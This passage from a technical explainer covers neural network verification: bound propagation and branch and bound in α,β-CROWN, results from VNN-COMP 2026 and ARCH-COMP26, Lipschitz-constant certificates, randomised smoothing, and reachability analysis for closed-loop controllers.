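In the example, x + 1 is never negative, so the first unit equals x + 1. The second can switch, and for it the lines are αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ ½(x + 1). Since f subtracts this unit, the lower bound on f uses the upper line and the upper bound uses the lower line:

f(x) ≥ (x + 1) − ½(x + 1) = ½(x + 1) ≥ 0

f(x) ≤ (x + 1) − αx = 1 + (1 − α)x ≤ 2 − α

A slope of 0 gives an upper bound of 2, which is no better than the interval bound, while a slope of 1 lowers the upper bound to 1 and makes the computed range exactly [0, 1].

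α,β-CROWN chooses the slopes by gradient ascent. Like PGD, this is a search that may miss the best answer, but here a miss is harmless. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, so a poor choice may leave a property unproven but can't produce a false proof.

In a larger network, the verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces each unit in the last layer with one of its two lines, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient. It then substitutes the weighted sums that feed those units and repeats this until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear bound F(x) ≥ a·x + b. The verifier minimizes this bound over the box by setting each input to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if it is negative. Each unit's lines depend on its l and u, which the verifier can compute by treating each unit in turn as the output. According to Li and colleagues,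 one backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. Linear bounds of this kind also exist for sine, tanh and multiplication, so the method isn't limited to ReLU networks.

The bound is rarely exact. If x ranges over [−2, 2], both units in the example can switch, and the best slopes give [−0.5, 1.5], while the true range is still [0, 1]. Interval bounds give [−2, 3].

### Branch and bound

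Bounds get tighter on smaller boxes, partly because fewer units can switch. Branch and bound uses this by computing a bound for the whole box and, if that is inconclusive, cutting the box in two and bounding each half. It drops any piece on which the bound proves the property and keeps cutting the rest.

In the example, splitting [−2, 2] at zero proves that f stays within [0, 1]. On the right half, both units are always active and f is exactly 1. On the left half, the second unit is always off, and the linear bounds on the first give [0, 1].

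Interval bounds improve more slowly. On the original range [−1, 1], a cut at zero gives [0, 1] on the left and [0, 2] on the right. The overall lower bound rises from −1 to its true value of 0, but the upper bound stays at 2. If we cut the right half into n equal pieces, the upper bound falls to 1 + 1/n. Proving that f is at most 1.01 therefore takes 100 pieces, and no finite number of pieces proves that it is at most 1.

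When there are several inputs, it matters which one is cut. α,β-CROWN can cut the longest side of the box, but Li and colleagues usually prefer to cut the input with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), the one to which the linear bound is most sensitive. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once. The verifier also keeps searching the pieces for counterexamples, which may be easier to find there than in the whole box.

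Splitting the input box becomes impractical when there are many inputs. Halving every side gives 32 pieces for five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² pieces for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values. Verifiers for large ReLU networks therefore tend to branch on the units, assuming that a unit is active in one branch and inactive in the other. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for the parameters that carry these assumptions into the bound. Once every unit is fixed, the problem is linear, so the procedure is complete, meaning that it eventually reaches an answer. It may need 2ⁿ branches for n units, but the bounds close most branches long before every unit is fixed.

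Developers are still finding ways to reduce the number of pieces. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the α,β-CROWN team describes a new step that removes parts of a box that cannot contain a violation. The team says this can more than halve the time needed to verify Lyapunov functions.

### A classifier that steers aircraft

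ACAS Xu has become the field's standard test because it has few inputs and a clear safety purpose. Its 45 networks are an early prototype for unmanned aircraft. They take in the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and output either "clear of conflict" or advice to turn. The option with the lowest score is chosen, so F is a rival's score minus the winner's, and proving that F stays positive for every rival proves that the aircraft will be given the same output.

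Katz and colleagues proved that the networks they checked always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. They proved that this advisory never appears when the intruder is close and on a collision course. Both properties hold across whole regions of possible encounters. They also proved that small perturbations around certain inputs leave the advisory unchanged. This stability cannot hold at every input, because the possible encounters form a connected region, so the advisory would then be the same everywhere.

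The usual test set checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. In 2017, the original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, three verifiers settled all 186. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47. Each counterexample gives the designer a specific encounter in which the network breaks a stated rule.

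Most of these proofs rely on branch and bound. SuperSimple, a basic verifier entered as a baseline, runs an attack and then linear relaxation with adjusted slopes, but never splits. It proved only 54 of the 139.

Each of these proofs covers a single decision. A series of correct advisories can still fail to keep two aircraft apart, depending on how both move between decisions. VNN-COMP focuses on properties of the network itself, although a few of its benchmarks, such as cersyve, include a plant's dynamics in the function being verified. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS*, by Sasaki, describes a companion competition that focuses on closed loops.

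### Certified training

The difficulty of a proof depends on a network's weights as well as on the function it computes. On [−1, 1], the network

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(−x)

has exactly the same output as f. But interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for g, the exact range, and [−1, 2] for f. ReluSplitter, a program behind one of the competition's benchmarks, exploits the same effect in the other direction. It rewrites a network so that more of its units can switch, which leaves the function unchanged but makes the property harder to prove.

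Certified training looks for weights that make the proof easy. It keeps the min-max objective of adversarial training but replaces the loss found by an attack with an upper bound on the loss, usually computed from intervals. For any network and input,

loss found by an attack ≤ true worst loss ≤ loss computed from bounds.

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbations an attack finds. That loss is only a lower bound on the true worst loss, which may stay high. Training to reduce an upper bound instead lowers the maximum value the true worst loss can take.

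The optimiser can tighten the bounds by finding better weights for the same function, as with f and g, or by making the function flatter. A flatter classifier is worse at telling similar images apart, so certified training tends to lower ordinary accuracy. For the controller u = −kx in the earlier example, interval bounds on the action are exact, so certified training would shrink the gain just as adversarial training did. The resulting controller could have a valid certificate of output stability but be unable to stabilise its plant.

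The VNN-COMP 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues gives figures for six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, a recent method that combines the loss found by an attack with the loss computed from intervals. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network.

| Images and limit per colour value | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
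|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The ordinary network on the RobustBench leaderboard has an accuracy of 94.78% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The standard-width networks score about 11 points lower at a perturbation limit of 2/255 and about 38 points lower at 8/255. Some of the difference may come from their different architectures.

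At a perturbation size of 8/255, the best adversarially trained network on the leaderboard scores 73.71% under attack, about twice the best certified accuracy in the table. A stronger attack could lower that score but not the certified accuracy. An engineer who needs a proof must currently accept many more mistakes on ordinary images.

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time, which makes some comparisons impossible. At 2/255, the true share of CIFAR-10 images that are classified correctly and stably is between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide network, and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard-width network. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy but may be the more robust of the two. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, argues that verification is becoming a major bottleneck, because better training is of limited use if nobody can prove the resulting guarantees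 in a reasonable time.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP began in 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all the programs on rented machines of equal cost. Programs earn no bonus for speed. On each benchmark, the program with the most points scores 100 and the others are scaled in proportion, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080. A benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the participants vote for it.

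In the 2026 main track, 13 programs competed on 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, up from seven programs and 16 benchmarks the year before. The highest possible score in 2026 was 2,400.

| Place | Verifier | Score | Properties proven | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
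| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Standard attacks evidently find counterexamples for most properties that fail, and the verifiers differ mainly in what they can prove. The scores also partly reflect tuning, because teams choose their own settings and some adjust them for each benchmark. The organisers suggest reducing tuning in future editions.

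A coding model wrote most of Vibecheck, the program in second place. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines established methods, including bound propagation and slope optimisation, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they describe as "maybe new". Vibecheck also came second in the smaller extended track. The same group's nnenum program came eleventh. Vibecheck's results suggest that turning published techniques into a fast verifier no longer takes a specialist team several years. It had no penalties in the main track, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the code is sound.

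The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and their size was a poor predictor of difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, though some of those properties allow changes to only a single pixel. It settled only 38 of 60 problems in a benchmark drawn from the six certified networks in the earlier table, and no other program settled more than 33. Kaulen had chosen 18 of the 60 because α,β-CROWN had already failed on them with 1,000 seconds for each, and the competition's time limit averaged six minutes. The traffic-sign benchmark uses networks whose weights are almost all +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of that benchmark's 45 properties, and no program proved any of the other nine.

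The score on one benchmark is in doubt. The program ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties of two small vision transformers, which are image classifiers with more complicated operations than a ReLU network. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. A false proof is penalized only if another program produces a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's makers had already removed the images on which their attacks succeeded. ACT received 10 penalties on other benchmarks, so its 77 extra proofs deserve some suspicion, but nobody has shown that any of them is wrong. They count in full and reduce α,β-CROWN's score on that benchmark to 61.5.

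## Proving output stability with Lipschitz constants and random noise

The verifiers in VNN-COMP start over for every new input and can take 1,000 seconds on a single image. Two other methods can certify any input without analysing the network unit by unit. One uses the network's Lipschitz constant, which an engineer can compute in advance. The other classifies many noisy copies of the input and counts how often each answer appears.

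### From a margin to a radius

The Lipschitz constant L of a function F is the largest ratio of output change to input change, so that

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

Distances here are Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of squared changes. Let F(x) be a classifier's vector of scores, and let the winning score lead the runner-up by a margin m. Moving the input by a distance r moves the score vector by at most Lr. A move of that length closes the gap fastest if it lowers the winner and raises the runner-up by Lr/√2 each, so the gap shrinks by at most √2·Lr. The label therefore cannot change within

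r = m/(√2·L).

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey et al., 2019) proves this result. Once the Lipschitz constant L is known, running the network once gives m, which is enough to compute the radius.

A large margin is weak evidence of stability if L is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 reduced it to zero, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. The other network, with L = 1, had a certified radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

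If a controller has a scalar output and Lipschitz constant L, an error of ε in its reading shifts the action by at most Lε in every state. The clipped controller from the running example has L = 0.7, which gives the 0.7ε in the earlier calculation of sensor error. But L does not depend on the direction of the action. The controllers u = −0.7x and u = 0.7x have the same Lipschitz constant, but the first produces the loop x⁺ = 0.5x and the second produces x⁺ = 1.9x.

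### Why multiplying the layers overestimates L

*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) notes that computing L exactly is NP-hard. Engineers therefore use upper bounds, which are safe because overestimating L only makes the certified radius smaller. The simplest bound is the product of the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is its largest singular value, which is the most it can lengthen a change in its input. ReLUs add no factor to the product because they never lengthen a change.

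The clipped controller is u = 1 − ReLU(0.7x + 1) + ReLU(0.7x − 1). A change of 1 in x changes the input of both units by 0.7, so the first layer has norm 0.7√2. The output layer subtracts one unit from the other and has norm √2. Multiplying the norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 1.4, twice the true value of 0.7. The bound is loose because the output layer amplifies a change by √2 only when the two units' outputs move in opposite directions, and neither output ever decreases as x increases.

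In deeper networks, these mismatches multiply. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give the example ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)), which is zero for every x although the product of its layer norms is a million. They cite earlier measurements in which such products were too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰.

Part of the looseness comes from how a network's weights are scaled. Halving the weights into a ReLU unit, along with its bias, and doubling the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged but can change the product. Kuang and colleagues searched for the best rescaling of a small network that reads handwritten digits, which lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A method based on semidefinite programming reached 17.88 but took almost five minutes.

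### Tightening the bound with LipSDP

The semidefinite approach began with LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, and the clipped controller is small enough to show it by hand. Compare two states. Let d be the difference in 0.7x between them, and let a and b be the resulting changes in the two units' outputs. A ReLU never reverses or enlarges a change, so a and b both lie between 0 and d. This means that a(d − a) ≥ 0 and b(d − b) ≥ 0. The action changes by b − a, and multiplying out shows that

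(b − a)² + 2a(d − a) + 2b(d − b) = d² − (a + b − d)².

The last two terms on the left are never negative, and the right side is at most d², so (b − a)² ≤ d². The action therefore changes by at most 0.7 per unit of x, which is the true Lipschitz constant.

LipSDP automates this argument. It writes one such inequality for each unit, multiplies each by a non-negative weight (2 in the example), and searches for the weights that prove the smallest L. The weights prove a given L if a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalues. That condition makes the search a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem for which standard solvers can find the global optimum.

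In 2019, computing this bound took 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues also took 12 minutes to bound a network of 500 layers with 50,000 units, by bounding blocks of five layers separately and multiplying the results. Xue and colleagues later broke the large matrix condition into smaller ones without loosening the bound. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes such methods as generally much less scalable than multiplying norms.

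LipSDP does not use the biases, the constants added inside each unit. Without the +1 and −1 inside its units, the clipped controller would output 1 for every x, so its Lipschitz constant would be zero. LipSDP would still return 0.7, because its bound has to hold for every choice of biases.

The original paper also proposed a version meant to be more accurate, with extra inequalities linking pairs of units. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed that this version is wrong. Its counterexample is a network with two hidden units that closely follows a cosine curve and has a Lipschitz constant of about 1. The faulty version accepts any positive bound for this network, however small. The version with one inequality per unit is still valid.

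### Layers that cannot amplify

An engineer can also avoid estimating L by building every layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so that the whole network's constant is at most 1. But if the layers shrink most changes, the network's output will vary much less than the bound allows. Designers therefore favour orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length.

Training has to keep the matrices orthogonal while it adjusts them. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, the weight matrix can be a rotation by a single trained angle t. Every value of t gives an orthogonal matrix, so ordinary gradient descent works. Larger layers can use the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is orthogonal for any square matrix θ. Other methods add a penalty for departing from orthogonality, but the matrices are then only approximately orthogonal and the strict bound no longer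 holds. A third approach changes the optimiser so that each step stays within the set of orthogonal matrices.

Designers often replace ReLU too, because it erases changes on its flat side. Sorting small groups of values or taking absolute values preserves more of the signal. Brau and colleagues report that suitable networks with L = 1 can approximate any single-output function with the same Lipschitz limit, but that nobody has proved this for functions with several outputs. A controller with one action could multiply such a network's output by 0.7 to get the required Lipschitz constant.

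A network with Lipschitz constant L = 1 can still have tiny margins, in which case its certificates are correct but cover radii too small to be useful. A common remedy is to subtract √2·ε from the correct label's score during training, which pushes the network toward margins large enough to certify a radius of ε.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used this approach to train networks with up to two billion parameters. Most earlier networks of this type were far smaller. LipNeXt alternates orthogonal matrices with shifts that move part of the image data by one position. Both operations preserve length. It avoids the attention layers used in transformers because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

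| Images | Parameters | Correct on unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, with generated training images | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

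These radii are Euclidean, so they look larger than they are when compared with the per-value limits in the previous section. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε moves the image a Euclidean distance of ε√3072, or about 55ε. A radius of 108/255 therefore covers changes of up to 1.95/255 in every value. For a limit of 2/255, the best network trained with computed bounds had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, about ten points above LipNeXt's 55.8%. LipNeXt was nine points more accurate on unaltered images, and its certificate also covers larger changes concentrated in a few pixels. The comparison is rough because LipNeXt was trained on extra images.

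Kuang and colleagues question whether special layers are needed. They trained networks that used sines and cosines in place of ReLU, constraining the plain product of norms, and got a lower loss than four specialised methods at most of the limits they tested. The product can be a very loose bound for a network trained without that constraint, but training with it can make the bound much tighter.

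Soundness still depends on the code. Power iteration can underestimate a layer's norm, so Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. They also caution that LipNeXt's claim to L = 1 depends on the numerical accuracy of the whole pipeline, because LipNeXt trains in reduced-precision arithmetic.

### Taking a vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can be applied without knowing the network's weights. It adds normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, to the input of any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to the noisy input.

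Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact guarantee. Suppose f gives label A to the noisy input with probability at least p_A and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then g returns A for every input within a Euclidean distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p). For σ = 0.25, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32 and a probability of 0.999 gives 0.77. At p = 0.5 the vote is tied and the radius is zero.

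Noisy copies of x follow a Gaussian distribution centered at x, and the base classifier f returns A on them with probability p. An attacker who moves the input by δ shifts this distribution by δ. The proof assumes the worst f consistent with p, which returns A on a region that has probability p under the original distribution and the lowest possible probability under the shifted one.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, identifies that region. It consists of the points where the original cloud is densest relative to the shifted one. At a displacement z from x, the ratio of the two densities is

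exp((‖δ‖² − 2δ·z)/(2σ²)),

which depends only on how far z reaches in the direction of δ. So the worst f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. To hold a share p of the original cloud, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the shift, the share of copies labelled A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), and this exceeds one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

The three-action controller from the running example has a flat boundary at a reading of 0.5. At a reading of 0.82 with σ = 0.25, it outputs −1 on 90% of noisy copies. The certified radius is 0.32, exactly the distance to the threshold. For a curved boundary, the true distance may be larger, but the probabilities alone are not enough to certify a larger radius.

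Smoothing is also a Lipschitz method, because for any base classifier, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance between inputs.

### The price of estimating p

For a neural network, nobody can compute p exactly, so the program estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. If that bound is not above one half, the program abstains.

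Suppose all n copies agree. If p were below 0.001^(1/n), the chance of a unanimous vote would be less than 0.001, so the program can use 0.001^(1/n) as its lower bound on p. This limits the radius even for a classifier that never changes its answer:

| Unanimous copies | Lower bound on p | Largest certified radius | With σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ | 0.62 |
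| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ | 0.95 |

On the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used, a certificate took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Predicting without a certificate was much faster, at 0.15 seconds for an ImageNet image with 100 noisy copies, but the program abstained on 12% of images.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, and the base classifier may be as fragile as before. Each certificate in these experiments also has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so a controller that made 100 certified decisions a second could issue a false certificate about every ten seconds. Reducing that chance to one in a billion would shrink the certified radius only slightly, since 100,000 noisy copies that all received the same label would still certify a radius of about 3.5σ.

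Noise also makes classification harder. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of images correctly and certified 49% at a radius of 0.5. The classifier with σ = 1 classified 44% correctly and certified 12% at a radius of 3. At a radius of 1, the best of these classifiers certified 37%, while the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt network, trained for that radius seven years later, certified 22.4%.

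### Small changes to every pixel

A Euclidean ball covers little of what an attacker can do by changing every coordinate slightly. In d dimensions, a ball of radius R contains a box of allowed changes only if the limit per coordinate is at most R/√d. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, √d is about 388, so a radius of 1 covers a change of up to 0.66/255 in every value. Covering 8/255 would take a radius of about 12. With 100,000 noisy copies, the noise level σ would have to exceed 3, which is more than three times the full brightness range. Euclidean certificates from Lipschitz constants have the same weakness.

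Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging 4 × 4 blocks of pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so an image with four times as many pixels along each side can tolerate four times the σ. But √d also grows fourfold, so the larger σ only keeps the per-pixel limit from shrinking. This dependence on √d matters much less for controllers with few inputs, such as an ACAS Xu network, whose five inputs give a √d of about 2.2. Cohen and colleagues also suspected that other noise distributions would suit other perturbation sets.

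A better base classifier also helps, by raising p. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Later work puts a denoiser, usually a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise), in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier and treats the two together as the base classifier. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so the certificate is valid no matter how badly the denoiser works.

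*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) credits this approach with the best certified accuracies at the time. The paper also found that the denoiser misestimates the noise, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Training the classifier to withstand these errors raised certified accuracy on three image datasets. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested another variant of denoising with a classifier that was 88.6% accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. Taking five votes from the classifier on each noisy copy increased certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Denoising and extra votes both add computation for every copy.

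### What fits into ten milliseconds

| Method | Guarantee | Perturbation set | Network size | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding the network | certain, if the verifier is sound | any box, and whole regions of inputs | up to 138 million parameters, for small perturbations | from under a second to 1,000 seconds or more |
| Lipschitz constant | certain, if L is a true upper bound | Euclidean ball around every input | up to 2 billion parameters in purpose-built networks | one run of the network |
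| Randomised smoothing | holds with a stated probability | Euclidean ball around one input | any network that is fast enough to sample | 15 to 110 seconds in 2019 |

A controller that acts every 10 milliseconds can use a Lipschitz certificate because the engineer computes L before deployment. Certifying an output then takes one run of the network, a subtraction and a division. If the output is a number, the bound Lε holds for every reading, so the certificate needs no further computation.

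Verifiers are usually too slow to run between a controller's actions. If the controller has only a few inputs, an engineer can verify its entire operating region in advance, as Katz and colleagues did for parts of ACAS Xu, which adds no computation while the controller runs. This isn't possible for a controller that uses camera images, because nobody can specify the set of images it will receive.

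Randomised smoothing is the hardest method to fit into 10 milliseconds. At the speed Cohen and colleagues measured on ImageNet, a network could process about nine noisy copies of an input in that time. Certifying any radius at a failure probability of 0.001 takes at least ten copies that all receive the same label, in addition to those used to guess the label. A graphics card ten times faster could process about 90 copies, which would limit the certified radius to less than 1.5σ.

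Small networks could in principle meet the deadline. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, so running it on 100,000 noisy copies of the input takes about 1.3 billion multiplications, which a graphics processor could finish in time. The controller would still need a safe action when the vote is too close to decide. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can cause such votes deliberately, with perturbations slightly smaller than the certified radius.

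## How perturbations carry through a whole run

Each certificate in the last two sections covers a single decision. In a closed loop, an error in one sensor reading can change every later input, and those changes can be larger than the original error.

A small sensor error at one step can cause a much larger change in the controller's input at the next. The three-action controller from the running example switches actions at readings of 0.5 and −0.5. Suppose the state is 0.45 and the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1. An exact reading gives an action of 0 and a next state of 0.54. A reading of 0.55 gives an action of −1 and a next state of −0.46, so an error of 0.1 changes the state the controller must respond to next by 1.

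An attacker who sees the state before choosing each error can repeat this. When the state is −0.46, a reading of −0.56 triggers an action of +1, which moves the state to 0.448. A reading of 0.548 then triggers −1 again. The attacker can make the controller push at full strength for fourteen steps in a row, whereas without errors it pushes in only four of them. The state stays small in both runs, so the harm depends on the penalty for each push.

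Certificates for single decisions protect a whole run if every one of them holds. If the attacker cannot change the first action, the second state is the same as without an attack, and the same reasoning applies to each later step. But once one certificate fails, the run can move to states that nobody has certified. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a guarantee built this way then becomes empty or impractical to compute. For a controller with a continuous output, the certificate usually fails at the first step, because almost any error changes the action a little.

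### Enclosing every state, one step at a time

The reachable set at a given time contains every state the closed loop can be in at that time, starting from a given set of states. Verifiers can rarely compute it exactly, so they compute an enclosure, a larger set guaranteed to contain it. Li and colleagues do this with α,β-CROWN. The program takes a box of states, bounds the closed-loop map over it, and returns a box that contains every possible next state. That box becomes the input for the next step. If no box contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe for all the steps computed. Sensor errors can be included as extra inputs with their own bounds.

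Any excess in one enclosure feeds into the next. With the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u and the controller u = −0.7x, the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.5x. If x starts anywhere in [0.9, 1.1], the true next set is [0.45, 0.55]. Bounding the plant's two terms separately puts 1.2x in [1.08, 1.32] and u in [−0.77, −0.63], and adding these ranges gives the wider enclosure [0.31, 0.69].

Reaching 0.31 would require x to be 0.9 in the plant's term and 1.1 in the controller's at the same time. The calculation allows this because it treats the action as independent of the state. It therefore adds the absolute values of the coefficients 1.2 and −0.7, which makes the set 1.9 times as wide. Keeping the dependence would let the coefficients partly cancel and halve the width.

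| Step | True set | Enclosure without the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.9, 1.1] | [0.9, 1.1] |
| 1 | [0.45, 0.55] | [0.31, 0.69] |
| 2 | [0.225, 0.275] | [−0.11, 0.61] |
| 3 | [0.113, 0.138] | [−0.56, 0.81] |
| 5 | [0.028, 0.034] | [−2.44, 2.51] |
| 7 | [0.007, 0.009] | [−5.72, 5.81] |

At step 7, the enclosure extends past 5, beyond which the limit on u makes recovery impossible. The calculation therefore cannot rule out divergence, even though the loop is converging quickly.

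### Keeping the action tied to the state

Linear bounds on the network restore the control input's dependence on the state x if the verifier substitutes them into the plant's rule before computing any range. For x in [0.9, 1.1], neither ReLU unit in this controller can switch, so the lower and upper bounds both equal −0.7x. The substitution gives 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x and the exact set [0.45, 0.55].

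With two or more state variables, boxes cause a further loss of precision even when the map is exact. Suppose the loop rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step. A square of starting states becomes a tilted square of the same size, but the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. Replacing the set with its box at every step doubles the width every two steps, although the true set never grows.

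A zonotope avoids this because it can tilt. It consists of a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each with its own multiplier between −1 and 1. A linear map turns a zonotope into another zonotope exactly, by transforming the centre and the vectors. Sharing multipliers between quantities also preserves the dependence between them. In the running example, x = 1 + 0.1λ with λ between −1 and 1, so the action is −0.7 − 0.07λ, with the same λ, and the next state is 0.5 + 0.05λ. A ReLU unit whose input can be positive or negative adds a new vector to cover the gap between its two bounding lines. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of the multipliers, so they can describe curved sets.

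Taylor models handle plants that follow differential equations, in which the state keeps changing while the controller holds its last action. A Taylor model writes a quantity as a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. For |x| ≤ 0.1, for example, sin x differs from x − x³/6 by less than 10⁻⁷. The polynomial preserves how the quantity depends on the initial state, and only the small remainder is treated as an ordinary interval.

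Splitting the starting set also tightens the result, whichever representation the verifier uses. If we cut [0.9, 1.1] into ten pieces and repeat the careless calculation on each, the union after one step is [0.436, 0.564], close to the true range. But each piece still widens by a factor of 1.9 per step. To keep every piece no wider than the original set for 20 steps, we would need about 376,000 pieces, even with only one state variable. Splitting therefore works best when the bounds already keep most of the dependence.

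### Proofs for closed loops in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for programs that verify whole control systems, with a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's eighth edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. immrax uses intervals and polytopes, and it assumes that the controller updates continuously instead of holding each action for a fixed period.

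Four of the benchmarks show the range of what the tools have to prove:

- In adaptive cruise control, the car ahead brakes suddenly. For the next 5 seconds, the gap must stay at or above 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds.
- TORA is a cart on a spring, steered by a rotating weight inside it. One controller must keep all four state variables between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. Two others must bring the cart into a target region within 5 seconds.
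- The unicycle is a simple model of a car that must reach a small region of positions, headings and speeds within 10 seconds, despite a small disturbance.
- VerticalCAS advises a pilot to climb or descend, using nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. The aircraft must not come within 100 feet vertically of an intruder at any of the next ten one-second steps, whatever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses.

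The table gives results for the three tools that kept the hold period, on every benchmark except VerticalCAS. "Open" means the tool reached no verdict, and a dash means it reported no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| TORA, stay in the box | proved, 9.0 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 66 s |
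| TORA, reach the target (sigmoid) | proved, 4.7 s | proved, 7.1 s | proved, 0.1 s |
| TORA, reach the target (tanh) | proved, 2.4 s | proved, 5.9 s | proved, 0.1 s |
| Unicycle | proved, 8.0 s | proved, 10.5 s | proved, 7.1 s |
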